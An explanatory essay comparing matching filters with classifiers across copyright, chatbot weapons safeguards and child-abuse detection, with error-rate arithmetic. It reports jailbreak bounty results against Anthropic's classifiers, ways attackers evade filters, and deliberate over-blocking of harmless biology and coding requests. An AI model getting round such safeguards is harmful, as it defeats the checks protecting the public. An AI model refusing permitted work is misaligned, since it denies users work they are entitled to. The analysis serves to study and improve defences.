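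Training data matter under US law because they can prove that the model's maker had access to a work. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) lists access as one of three conditions for infringement. The other two are that the output is substantially similar to the protected parts of the work and that no defence such as fair use applies. A matching system can provide some evidence of similarity, but it can't separate protected expression from unprotected facts and ideas, or determine whether a defence applies. The paper notes that by February 2026 no court had ruled decisively on whether outputs can be infringing copies, largely because plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of such outputs.

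Fingerprints are even less able to match a style. The test in copyright law is whether two works are substantially similar, but Liang and Lu (2026) observe in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* that a model can closely imitate an artist's style without copying any content. They propose instead that an output infringes on a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data.

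To apply this test, an output filter would have to know what the model would have produced after training on everything except the work in question, which it can't determine from the output. Liang and Lu study the rule mathematically and find that its effect depends on how often people create exceptional works. If such works are rare enough, every work eventually becomes replaceable as the collection grows, and the rule stops restricting the model, but if exceptional works keep appearing, the rule can keep restricting it indefinitely.

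### Are copyright filters easy to build?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *Generative AI’s end-run around copyright won’t be resolved by the courts* that developers can solve the problem of outputs that resemble protected works. They wrote it soon after The New York Times sued OpenAI over near-verbatim copies of its articles. They suggest looking up text in a web search index as the model generates it and replacing any copyrighted match with a note. For images, they say that detecting close copies is a solved problem and that building a classifier for copyrighted characters is trivial.

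Some critics don't think output filters would do much for writers and artists. Most users want an answer that draws on a newspaper's reporting, not a copy of the article, and a filter wouldn't block such answers. In these critics' view, the real injustice is that companies train models on people's work without paying them.

Later research supports Narayanan and Kapoor's technical claim for long exact quotations, which BloomScrub removes with little downside. Close paraphrases are harder. They acknowledged that the comparison with known works would have to catch copying even when the wording changed, and they expected developers to achieve this, but the defences that *CopyBench* tested had not done so.

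The evidence on characters is thin. ChatGPT recognised the characters in all nine Midjourney pictures cited, but with so small a sample the true miss rate could be as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The characters were also famous, which probably made them easier to recognise. The test included no harmless pictures, so it could not measure false positives.

In the comments on the article that supplied the nine pictures, one of its authors objected that filters would fail on less famous works. The author cited a remark quoted in the article that everyone knows what Mario looks like, but nobody would recognise a little-known photographer's picture of an otter.

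This objection is strong against a classifier that depends on fame or a database that depends on registration, but weaker against a fingerprint. If the model copied the otter from its training data, the developer has had the photograph and could have fingerprinted it, however obscure it was. The difficulty is then the size of the database. By the earlier arithmetic, if a developer compared outputs with a billion training pictures as alike as the celebrity portraits, a harmless picture would have about a 5 per cent chance of a false match at the stricter PhotoDNA threshold. A more varied collection would produce far fewer false matches, but the filter would probably still need a more discriminating fingerprint or a second check.

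### Would they block parody and quotation?

The European Union's AI Act led to a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, with a chapter on copyright. In the second draft, developers were asked to make their "best efforts" to prevent overfitting, where a model follows its training data too closely. The aim was to reduce the risk of infringing outputs "identical or recognizably similar" to protected works. De Cock (2025), a lobbyist for technology companies and non-profit groups, warned in *From Upload to Output Filters* that this could amount to a demand for copyright filters.

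De Cock's main argument is that the EU's exceptions for parody, pastiche and criticism depend on what people do with a work, but an output filter acts before the user has done anything. Upload filters deal with material that someone is about to publish, whereas a chatbot's answer is normally visible to one person. If that person later publishes it, the existing rules for platforms apply. She also fears that filters would stop outputs "in the style of" an artist and so extend copyright to style, which it doesn't protect.

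The record of upload filters supports her concern about lawful uses but not the contrast she draws. Content ID flagged the New York University panel on similar songs even though the discussion was audible. An output filter may have more context than an upload filter if its operator lets it read the user's request, though a request for a parody doesn't guarantee that the output is one.

Parody and quotation face different risks from filters. A parody of a song usually has new words, so a filter that looks for long exact matches will let most of it through. But listeners have to recognise the original for the joke to work, so a filter for anything "recognizably similar" would tend to catch successful parodies. A critic's quotation is exact by definition. Under Microsoft's limit, a twelve-word quotation from a song is too long, even in a serious essay about the song.

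The final code, published in July 2025, calls for proportionate technical safeguards to keep models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. As written, this does not restrict lawful parody or quotation. But a developer that relies on a matching filter has to choose how long a match must be before the filter blocks it, and any length will block some lawful copies or let some infringing ones through.

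Much of the harm a filter causes depends on what it does after a match. Rightsholders on YouTube usually take the revenue instead of blocking the video, and GitHub can show programmers the source of matching code. A chatbot that matches song lyrics could similarly name the song and shorten the excerpt. Rewriting the passage, as BloomScrub does, is riskier for a critic, who needs the exact words and may not notice that the filter has changed them.

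## How does a classifier judge an output with no original, and how often is it wrong?

Developers train output classifiers to stop forbidden material that has no known original, such as newly written instructions for making a nerve agent. Anthropic published one such design in 2025 and, in January 2026, a successor that needs much less compute. Both target information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

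### From written rules to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of rules in ordinary language, called a constitution. It names forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and closely related permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. The researchers consider the permitted list essential for limiting needless refusals.

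A language model with no safety training then writes requests that cover each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples to produce more, and the researchers add harmless material from contractors. They then train a small language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. In the main 2025 version, this was a modified Claude 3.5 Haiku, which checked the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

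The labels therefore depend on how another language model interpreted the rules. If that model labels questions about storing fertiliser as "acquiring restricted chemicals", thousands of examples may carry the same mistake. The effect would be similar to that of the badly written rule in the earlier example of police cartoons, even though the rule here might be clear.

Meta's Llama Guard, first released in December 2023, is a classifier that anyone can download. Each time it checks a conversation, it reads a list of forbidden categories and answers "safe" or "unsafe" with the category. An operator can edit the list without retraining and can measure the errors on its own traffic, whereas outsiders can test Anthropic's classifiers only by using its products. Sharma and colleagues also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the classifier, with instructions but no classifier training. It refused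 more ordinary traffic than their trained classifiers and cost more to run, partly because it was a larger model.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The 2025 design has one classifier for the user's request and another for the answer. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer there.

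This gives a long answer many chances to trigger a false alarm, because a single high score is enough. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk by averaging scores. In training it uses the mean of 16 consecutive scores, and in operation it uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. The invented scores below show the effect with four tokens, where positive numbers mean "probably harmful".

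| Text | Scores | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| History book that names a nerve agent once | −3, −3, 6, −4 | 6 | −1 |
| Instructions for making one | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 3 | 2 |

If the classifier averages the scores and uses a threshold of zero, it stops only the instructions. If it judged by single scores instead, any threshold low enough to stop the instructions would also stop the history book, because the history book's highest score is greater than the instructions' highest.

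Training is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Suppose two answers open with the same advice about ventilation, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50 per cent, although the opening is harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each position t in the answer a weight that depends on its averaged score z:

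w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ)

The sum runs over all positions s, and the researchers set τ to 1. If a harmful answer has scores of −4, −2 and 3 at three positions, the weights are about 0.1, 0.7 and 99.2 per cent. Training then depends almost entirely on the passage where the answer became dangerous, and the opening can still score low. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring passage, so a confident false alarm brings a large penalty.

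### Where to set the threshold

Sharma and colleagues tuned an early prototype to resist attacks and accepted the false alarms. It refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For later versions, they greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects, varied the training examples more and chose new thresholds.

They tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on the false positive rate. The rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On single questions from WildChat, it could be no higher than 5 per cent.

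The resulting system refused about 19 more conversations in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. With so few cases, the true increase could be about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

That version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same method to a different set of rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74 per cent. A classifier's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on how much the rules forbid, so comparing two products by that rate alone can be misleading.

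### A cheap check followed by a costly one

An answer that says to mix two powders and heat them slowly could be part of a cake recipe or instructions for making something dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It needed 50 per cent more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so they looked for a way to use it less often.

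Their solution was to screen every exchange with a check that uses little compute and pass only the suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because it does not refuse anything itself.

In the final system, the first check is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

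For exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose a student asks why nerve agents stop people from breathing, the probe gives the exchange a 3, and the system refuses any exchange with a final score above zero. If the second classifier gives it −5, the final score is −0.6 and the student gets an answer. If the second classifier gives it −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system refuses, even though the second classifier, which is the better one, scored the exchange as harmless.

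Anthropic tested the system for a month from 1 December 2025 on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a "shadow" deployment alongside the live service. The probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic and the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent, so the second stage cleared more than 99 per cent of the exchanges it received.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Production queries refused |
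|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073 per cent |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038 per cent |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 per cent |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050 per cent |

The final system uses far less compute than the older design, but its refusal rate is only about a third lower. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073 per cent for the older design and 0.05 per cent for the final system. They compare the 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, which suggests a fall of almost nine tenths. The final system also refuses more than the two designs in the middle of the table, which use more compute.

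The two numbers also measure different things, and neither is strictly a false positive rate. The 0.38 is the increase over the refusals the model would have made by itself, while the 0.05 includes every flag, even correct ones and those on requests the model would have declined anyway.

Google describes a similar arrangement in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which sets two thresholds for the probe and calls a slower, more accurate language model only for scores between them. Widening the gap between the thresholds takes more compute but leaves fewer decisions to the probe alone. In this design the probe's confident mistakes never reach the language model, whereas Anthropic sends every suspicious exchange to the second stage.

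### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

A rate as low as 0.05 per cent depends on narrow rules. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions.

That figure is a share of sessions, while the 0.05 per cent is a share of individual queries. If a session contained 20 queries and the errors were independent, a rate of 0.05 per cent per query would affect about 1 per cent of sessions. Under those assumptions, Fable's classifiers could have affected up to five times as many sessions as the earlier system would have.

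Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the company recognised some harmless requests would be blocked at first. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* reported that Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, found that the classifier fired at the start of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". The greeting can hardly have been the cause, and his coding tool may have sent other text with it. Silicon Canals complained that Fable could not explain what a prion is without handing over to the weaker model. It also quoted Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

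Specialised work set off the classifiers more often than ordinary conversation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable switch models on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its index, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Software developers who used the model directly got no answer after a flag unless they had set up a fallback.

Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June it added a classifier to close a gap in the cybersecurity safeguards, and accepted that the classifier would flag more routine coding and debugging.

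Another source of false positives was Anthropic's decision to make its safeguards visible to users. Fable 5 had launched with some safeguards that worked without telling the user. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic apologised and promised to make them visible. It had chosen hidden safeguards because it could aim them more narrowly, with very few false positives. A visible safeguard has to be broader because people can probe it to find its limits. Anthropic warned that the change would cause more false positives until it had improved the classifiers.

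In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe permitted uses in detail, then retrained the classifier on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. The new version therefore let through at least that share of the biology requests that the launch version stopped. Unless the new classifier misses many requests it should catch, the great majority of those early blocks were unnecessary under the revised rules.

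Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) again reports 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, but this may be the August improvement rather than a second one. For cybersecurity, ITPro reports 60 per cent fewer false positives. According to the model's system card, in which Anthropic documents its safety tests, the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

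Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps strong safeguards in both fields, and that organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply for a version called Mythos. On a help page that covers the new model, Anthropic says it is still working to reduce false positives. A percentage reduction doesn't show how many harmless requests a classifier still blocks. An 85 per cent cut leaves 15 wrong blocks per 10,000 requests if there were 100 before, and 150 if there were 1,000.

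OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, has biology classifiers that are separate from the model's own tendency to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that every version with the full safeguards refused a test task about evading biological screening. This is useful evidence about dangerous requests, but a filter that refused every biology question would also have refused the task.

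### Matching and classifying on the same harm

Child abuse material allows a rare comparison of the two methods, because companies use matching to find known images and classifiers to find new ones. Yubo, a social network popular with teenagers, uses software to flag new abuse material and grooming, in which an adult solicits a child. It told the European Commission that its moderators took no action on 20 per cent of flagged cases in 2023 and 13 per cent in 2024. Google's reviewers rejected 0.54 per cent of hash matches in 2024, so Yubo's rate that year was about 24 times as high.

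The difference is in the expected direction, but its size means little. Google's reviewers had to decide whether a picture was abuse material, while Yubo's moderators had to decide whether to act, often after reading a conversation. Yubo's moderators might have taken no action because the evidence was unclear, even if the adult was grooming a child. The Commission's report is also inconsistent about what Yubo counted, since one column refers only to grooming and another includes new images.

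The improvement from 20 to 13 per cent is equally hard to interpret. Yubo reported 7,720 cases in 2023 and 4,484 in 2024, a fall of 42 per cent. A higher threshold would have reduced both errors and cases found, but so would a better classifier combined with fewer offenders. Google uses both classifiers and hashes, so it could have provided a fairer comparison, but its reported ratio covers only the hashes.

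In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, who campaigns against the scanning of private messages, argues that error rates of 13 to 20 per cent affect thousands of innocent users. If Yubo's reported cases are the ones its moderators acted on, about 2,600 further flags over the two years led to no action. Breyer's "thousands" is therefore about right, but nobody has shown that all those people were innocent. The error rates describe the software before any human review, so errors that reach the police should be rarer. They do not support Breyer's further claim that the software must be even less accurate than reported because the figures leave out human review.

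### A billion items

Classifiers have a much harder task than Yubo's figures suggest when the forbidden material is very rare. In 2024, Microsoft detected about 2.7 abusive items per million checked. The true share is unknown, but we can use this rate as an example. Suppose a matching system and a classifier each check a billion items and find 90 per cent of the forbidden ones. Suppose also that the matching system wrongly flags one in a billion harmless items, while the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand.

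| | Matching system | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden items present | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Forbidden items flagged | 2,430 | 2,430 |
| Harmless items flagged | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| False discovery rate | 0.04 per cent | 99.8 per cent |

The assumed rate of one error in a billion favors the matching system. The earlier estimate from company reports, about one in 70 million, would give 14 false matches instead of one, but this hardly changes the comparison. The example also leaves out new images, which a platform can find only by asking people to report them or by using a classifier and accepting its errors.

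For half the classifier's flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one harmless item in about 410,000. For only 13 per cent of its flags to be wrong, as at Yubo, it could wrongly flag only one in about 2.7 million. Yubo's software is unlikely to be that accurate. Grooming is probably far more common in the conversations it checks than abuse images are in Microsoft's traffic, or Yubo may flag only the clearest cases.

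People could review the million false flags. At one minute each, that would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for eight people. But the reviewers would look at more than 400 harmless private pictures for every abusive one.

Chatbot filters can make errors in similar numbers. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, a billion exchanges produce 500,000 refusals. For even half of those to be correct, at least one exchange in 4,000 would have to contain forbidden weapons information. If the true share were one in a million, at most 1,000 refusals would be correct and at least 499,000 would be mistakes.

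Whether that is acceptable depends on what a refusal leads to. Stopping a few hundred serious attempts to build a weapon may justify costing half a million people a minute each. The harm would be far too great if each flag closed an account or brought in the police.

### The father's photographs

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father she called Mark. His toddler had a swollen penis, and a nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video appointment with a doctor. Mark's phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers. Google flagged them as child abuse, closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google did not restore the account.

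Mark had only just taken the pictures, so no hash list could have contained them, and the flag came from a classifier. It had correctly detected a child's genitals. The pictures were innocent because the nurse had asked for them, but nothing in them showed that. Google had people review such flags, and it told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness. The police reached the opposite conclusion from the reviewers about the same photographs.

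Settling Mark's case required finding out why he took the photographs, which no comparison with an original could have revealed. The police were in a better position to find out than a reviewer at Google.

### Who decides that a refusal was wrong?

Biology raises the same problem without any hidden facts about a family. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop the blood pressure drug captopril. Anthropic explained when it revised the biology rules that such research can look the same whether a person wants to cure a disease or cause one. Fable still passed such questions to a weaker model after the August update.

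The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, refusing a vaccine researcher is correct if the rules cover vaccine research, so a published error rate means little without the rules behind it. Suppose a classifier stops 100 requests, of which 60 come from scientists doing legitimate work in a restricted field, 30 are everyday health questions and 10 are dangerous. Anthropic would count only the 30 health questions as mistakes, while users would also count the scientists' 60 requests, for a total of 90.

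Differences between national laws are another source of disagreement. Sweden told the Commission that some of the abuse reports it receives don't concern crimes under Swedish law. A flag can therefore be correct under American law or a platform's rules and still be useless to the police who receive it.

People applying the same rules will disagree about borderline cases, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a classifier's errors. Suppose reviewers read a million answers that the classifier let through, of which 100 are forbidden. If they identify all 100 but also wrongly mark one in a thousand harmless answers as forbidden, they will report about 1,100 misses, eleven times the true number.

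Automated graders have similar trouble. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an attack had worked by comparing each answer with a checklist. They report that the model had difficulty telling harmless knowledge from usable instructions, which may have led it to count some failed attacks as successes and some successful ones as failures.

Errors also affect some people more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added more false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If errors were spread evenly, a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would give a person who sent 1,000 queries about a 39 per cent chance of at least one refusal. In practice, a toxicologist may be refused several times a week and a novelist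 never.

Language can have the same effect, as it did for the text-matching filter that was much stricter in Russian than in English. Translating the training examples should help a classifier, but we can't tell from an overall refusal rate whether it has. If Swahili speakers sent 1 per cent of all queries and the classifier wrongly refused one in a hundred of them, those refusals would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate, even though the rate for Swahili speakers would be 20 times the 0.05 per cent that Anthropic reported for all its traffic.

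## What do the two kinds of filter miss, and does evasion work the same way?

A filter's misses are much harder to count than its false alarms. Someone who is wrongly blocked may complain, but someone who wanted forbidden material and got it has no reason to tell anyone.

Matching systems miss forbidden material for three main reasons. The item may be missing from the reference database, as many independent recordings are from Content ID. It may have entered the database only after copies had spread. Or a copy may have changed so much that its fingerprint no longer falls within the threshold. The face study found that fingerprints also miss some very similar pictures that nobody has altered.

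### The Christchurch video

The Christchurch attack of March 2019 shows how quickly misses from late entries and altered copies can accumulate. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) gives Facebook's account. The gunman broadcast live for 17 minutes, so no database could have contained the video. It had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. By the time the New Zealand police alerted Facebook and the company removed the video, it had about 4,000 views, and someone had already posted a link to a copy on another site.

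Facebook then hashed the original so that its systems could find similar videos. In the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after they had appeared, so about one in five of the copies it found had got past the upload check. Some of these may have been uploaded before Facebook hashed the original. The true share was probably higher, because the count leaves out copies that nobody found.

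Facebook identified more than 800 visually distinct variants of the video. Rosen attributes them to a group of people who kept editing the video to avoid detection and to many others who changed it by accident, for example by filming a television news report with a phone. Islamic State propaganda had been easier to block because fewer people re-recorded it. Facebook also started comparing soundtracks, which could identify a copy even when the picture had changed too much to match.

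Facebook also had classifiers for violent video, but they did not flag the broadcast. Rosen explains that such a system needs thousands of examples of a particular kind of content, and that attacks like this one are rare. The classifier would also have had to distinguish the attack from live-streamed video games. If it had flagged thousands of games, reviewers might have missed the real emergencies. A classifier can flag a video it was not trained on, but it can miss a kind of event that is rare in its training data.

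### New pictures and old lists

Matching works best when people share the same material repeatedly. NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, describes images of one child that have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files it receives. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent it 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were distinct, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were distinct. These figures probably exaggerate how much of the material is repeated, because companies find known files more easily than new ones.

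Generative models weaken this advantage. Suppose people upload one forbidden picture 1,000 times, and it enters the reference database after the tenth upload. A perfect matching system can stop the other 990. If people instead upload 1,000 different forbidden pictures made by a model, once each, the system stops none of them, even if reviewers later add every picture to the database.

Reviewers also work much more slowly than a model can generate images. NCMEC's analysts review each picture or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. Skipping some of these reviews would make the list grow faster but let in more wrong entries like the Colombian police cartoon. Assessors at IWF, the British charity, graded about 1,400 images and videos a day in 2025. A single computer generating one picture every ten seconds could produce 8,640 a day, about six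 times as many.

So far, AI-generated material is a small part of what IWF finds. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 8,029 criminal images and videos made with AI in 2025, equal to less than 2 per cent of the number its assessors graded that year. But the number of AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. IWF cautions that its counts depend partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports.

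The trend in images was less regular. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for images. IWF's two-year total implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them still images, and its analysts think some offenders then switched to video. The half-year figure is still high, but comparing it only with 2025 makes the growth look steadier than it was.

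Companies' own labels would give a much lower count of AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the reports had marked only about 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The companies had found and reported these files, but usually without saying that AI was involved.

A reference list can still help when someone gives a model an existing picture to alter. In 2025, NCMEC received about 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. In about 175,000 of these, the user had supplied a file, and in most of those, the file was already abuse material. If the file is on a hash list, the service can stop the request before the model produces anything. But services can also find these cases most easily. A person who only types a description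 leaves no picture to match, so text-only requests are probably more common than the reports suggest.

Lists can also include some pictures before they spread. Through NCMEC's Take It Down service, people can submit hashes of sexual images of themselves from before they turned 18, and participating platforms can then look for copies. It received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos. The service cannot help people who don't know that a picture exists.

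Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem when they screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025, *Science*) found that the screening software missed some proteins that AI had redesigned. After developers updated the software, it caught most of them.

Classifiers can find new material, but their developers rarely publish how much they miss. The European Commission notes that Thorn, a child-safety organisation, says its classifier can reach 99 per cent precision, which means that 99 of every 100 flags are correct. Suppose a service carries 1,000 abusive pictures and the classifier flags 100 pictures, 99 of which are abusive. Its precision is 99 per cent, but it has missed 901 abusive pictures.

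### What testers found in Anthropic's classifiers

The best evidence about what classifiers miss comes from developers who pay people to attack them. In a test published in 2025, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards that worked on all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. They were attacking the early prototype that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it easier to defend than a usable product would have been. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty on its first generation of classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

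Cunningham and colleagues tested four later systems with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed enough answers to more than five of the eight questions. An answer was detailed enough if it met at least half as many checklist items as an answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
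|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and its one serious failure took 30 hours to find. The main fix since the oldest design was to judge each answer together with the request. This addressed a weakness that many different attacks had exploited, and the rate of serious failures fell by about half.

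The later improvement is less certain. If the final system were as easy to break as the one before it, testers making 198,000 attempts would find at most one serious failure about half the time. Even if it were as weak as the oldest design, they would have about a 12 per cent chance of finding so few. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests, and the systems protected different models.

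The results in the last column depend on who was testing. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with considerable effort and automated tools. A count of zero from paid volunteers is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded group could achieve.

Filters look stronger when tested on stored attacks. Cunningham and colleagues ran their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, and about 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that their method may understate the rate. The people who wrote those attacks had also never faced the probe, so they could not adjust to it. Steinebach's tests of PhotoDNA had the same limitation, because nobody chose the changes to the pictures by trial and error.

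### What an attempt costs and what it teaches

Someone trying to get past either kind of filter, whether by uploading a version of a file or trying a wording on a chatbot, learns at least whether the attempt worked. They may be able to reuse what worked on other material.

The uploader already has the video, though, and can easily check that an altered copy is still worth watching. A person who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions wants information they don't have, so they may not be able to tell whether the answer is right. This matters because getting past a classifier can make the answers worse. Without any attack, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent on a set of difficult science questions. Its score fell to 32.3 per cent with one kind of attack and 49 per cent with another. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy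 less.

The two users can also face very different risks when an attempt fails. Testers of Anthropic's final system made an attempt about every 32 seconds on average. A person who uploads known child abuse material takes a much greater risk, because US companies must report such material when they become aware of it, and one match can lead to a police investigation. Uploading a copyrighted song is far less risky, and the Content ID audit tested thousands of private videos.

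The false discovery rate helps explain why operators can punish some attempts more severely than others. Reviewers confirm nearly all of Google's hash matches, so a company can reasonably act on a single one. If most of a classifier's flags are false, closing an account after each flag would mainly punish innocent people. The operator then has to tolerate many failed attempts, so users can keep trying with little risk of losing their accounts. It can look for users with an unusual number of flags, but people with legitimate reasons for their requests, such as toxicologists, may also have many.

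A miss also has different consequences. Facebook could still remove the 300,000 copies that got past its upload check, and so limit how many people saw them. A chatbot's operator can't remove a dangerous answer that a user has already saved.

### Fixing a miss and sharing the fix

Adding a hash to a database usually helps catch only one item and its close copies, so Facebook had to catalogue more than 800 versions of the Christchurch video. The work was still worthwhile, because the company removed an average of almost 1,900 copies per version in the first day, though the number no doubt varied widely. Changes to the matching software can improve detection of many items at once. Comparing soundtracks caught visually different copies of the same video, and a 2023 Microsoft update improved PhotoDNA's detection of some altered copies of any picture on the list.

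Fixing a classifier usually changes how it treats a whole family of outputs. This helps when attackers can reword a request endlessly, but it also makes side effects more likely. When Anthropic tightened Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, for example, it accepted more false alarms on routine coding. Adding a hash for one more copy of the Christchurch video had no comparable effect on unrelated videos.

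Some gaps may also be impossible for certain kinds of filter to close. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers prompt filters that run much faster than the model and have no access to its internals. It proves that if time-lock puzzles exist (cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of computing time to solve), someone can build a language model for which no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof concerns a specially constructed model, so it does not show that today's chatbots have this weakness. A related result covers output filters, even those with more computing power than the model, but it matters only where the harm in an answer is itself hard to recognise, which excludes instructions that any chemist would recognise as dangerous.

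Companies can share hashes much more easily than most classifier fixes. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook shared more than 800 distinct videos with other companies through the GIFCT database after the Christchurch attack. A company that receives a hash can look for that version of the video without first having to find it independently, provided it uses a compatible hash function. NCMEC also shares 12.1 million hashes, but only 78 providers had chosen to receive them by the end of 2025. More than 2,000 providers are registered to send reports to NCMEC, although many of them may not host pictures or videos.

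Companies can share some classifiers too. Anyone can download Meta's Llama Guard, and Discord, a chat platform, has released a tool for detecting known and new abuse images. A probe like Anthropic's is harder to share because its weights fit the activations of one particular model, so another company would have to train its own.

Developers could instead exchange the attacks that worked and the answers they produced. But a collection of successful attacks on weapons safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked, whereas a list of hashes contains no usable pictures. A company that received the collection would also have to retrain its classifier, then check that it had not started blocking chemistry students' legitimate questions.

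## What can a person do when a filter is wrong, and who checks it?

To challenge a filter's decision, a person has to know what the filter found. The operator of a matching system can in principle show the user, a reviewer or a judge the two items the system compared. A user who disagrees with an output classifier's score has no second item to compare with the output.

### Two reports on one essay

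Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check students' work, offers both kinds of evidence about the same essay. Its similarity report compares the essay with web pages, publications and earlier student papers, highlights the matching passages and names their sources. The software produces the same match whether the student copied a page without credit or quoted it properly, but a teacher who opens the source can tell which in a minute.

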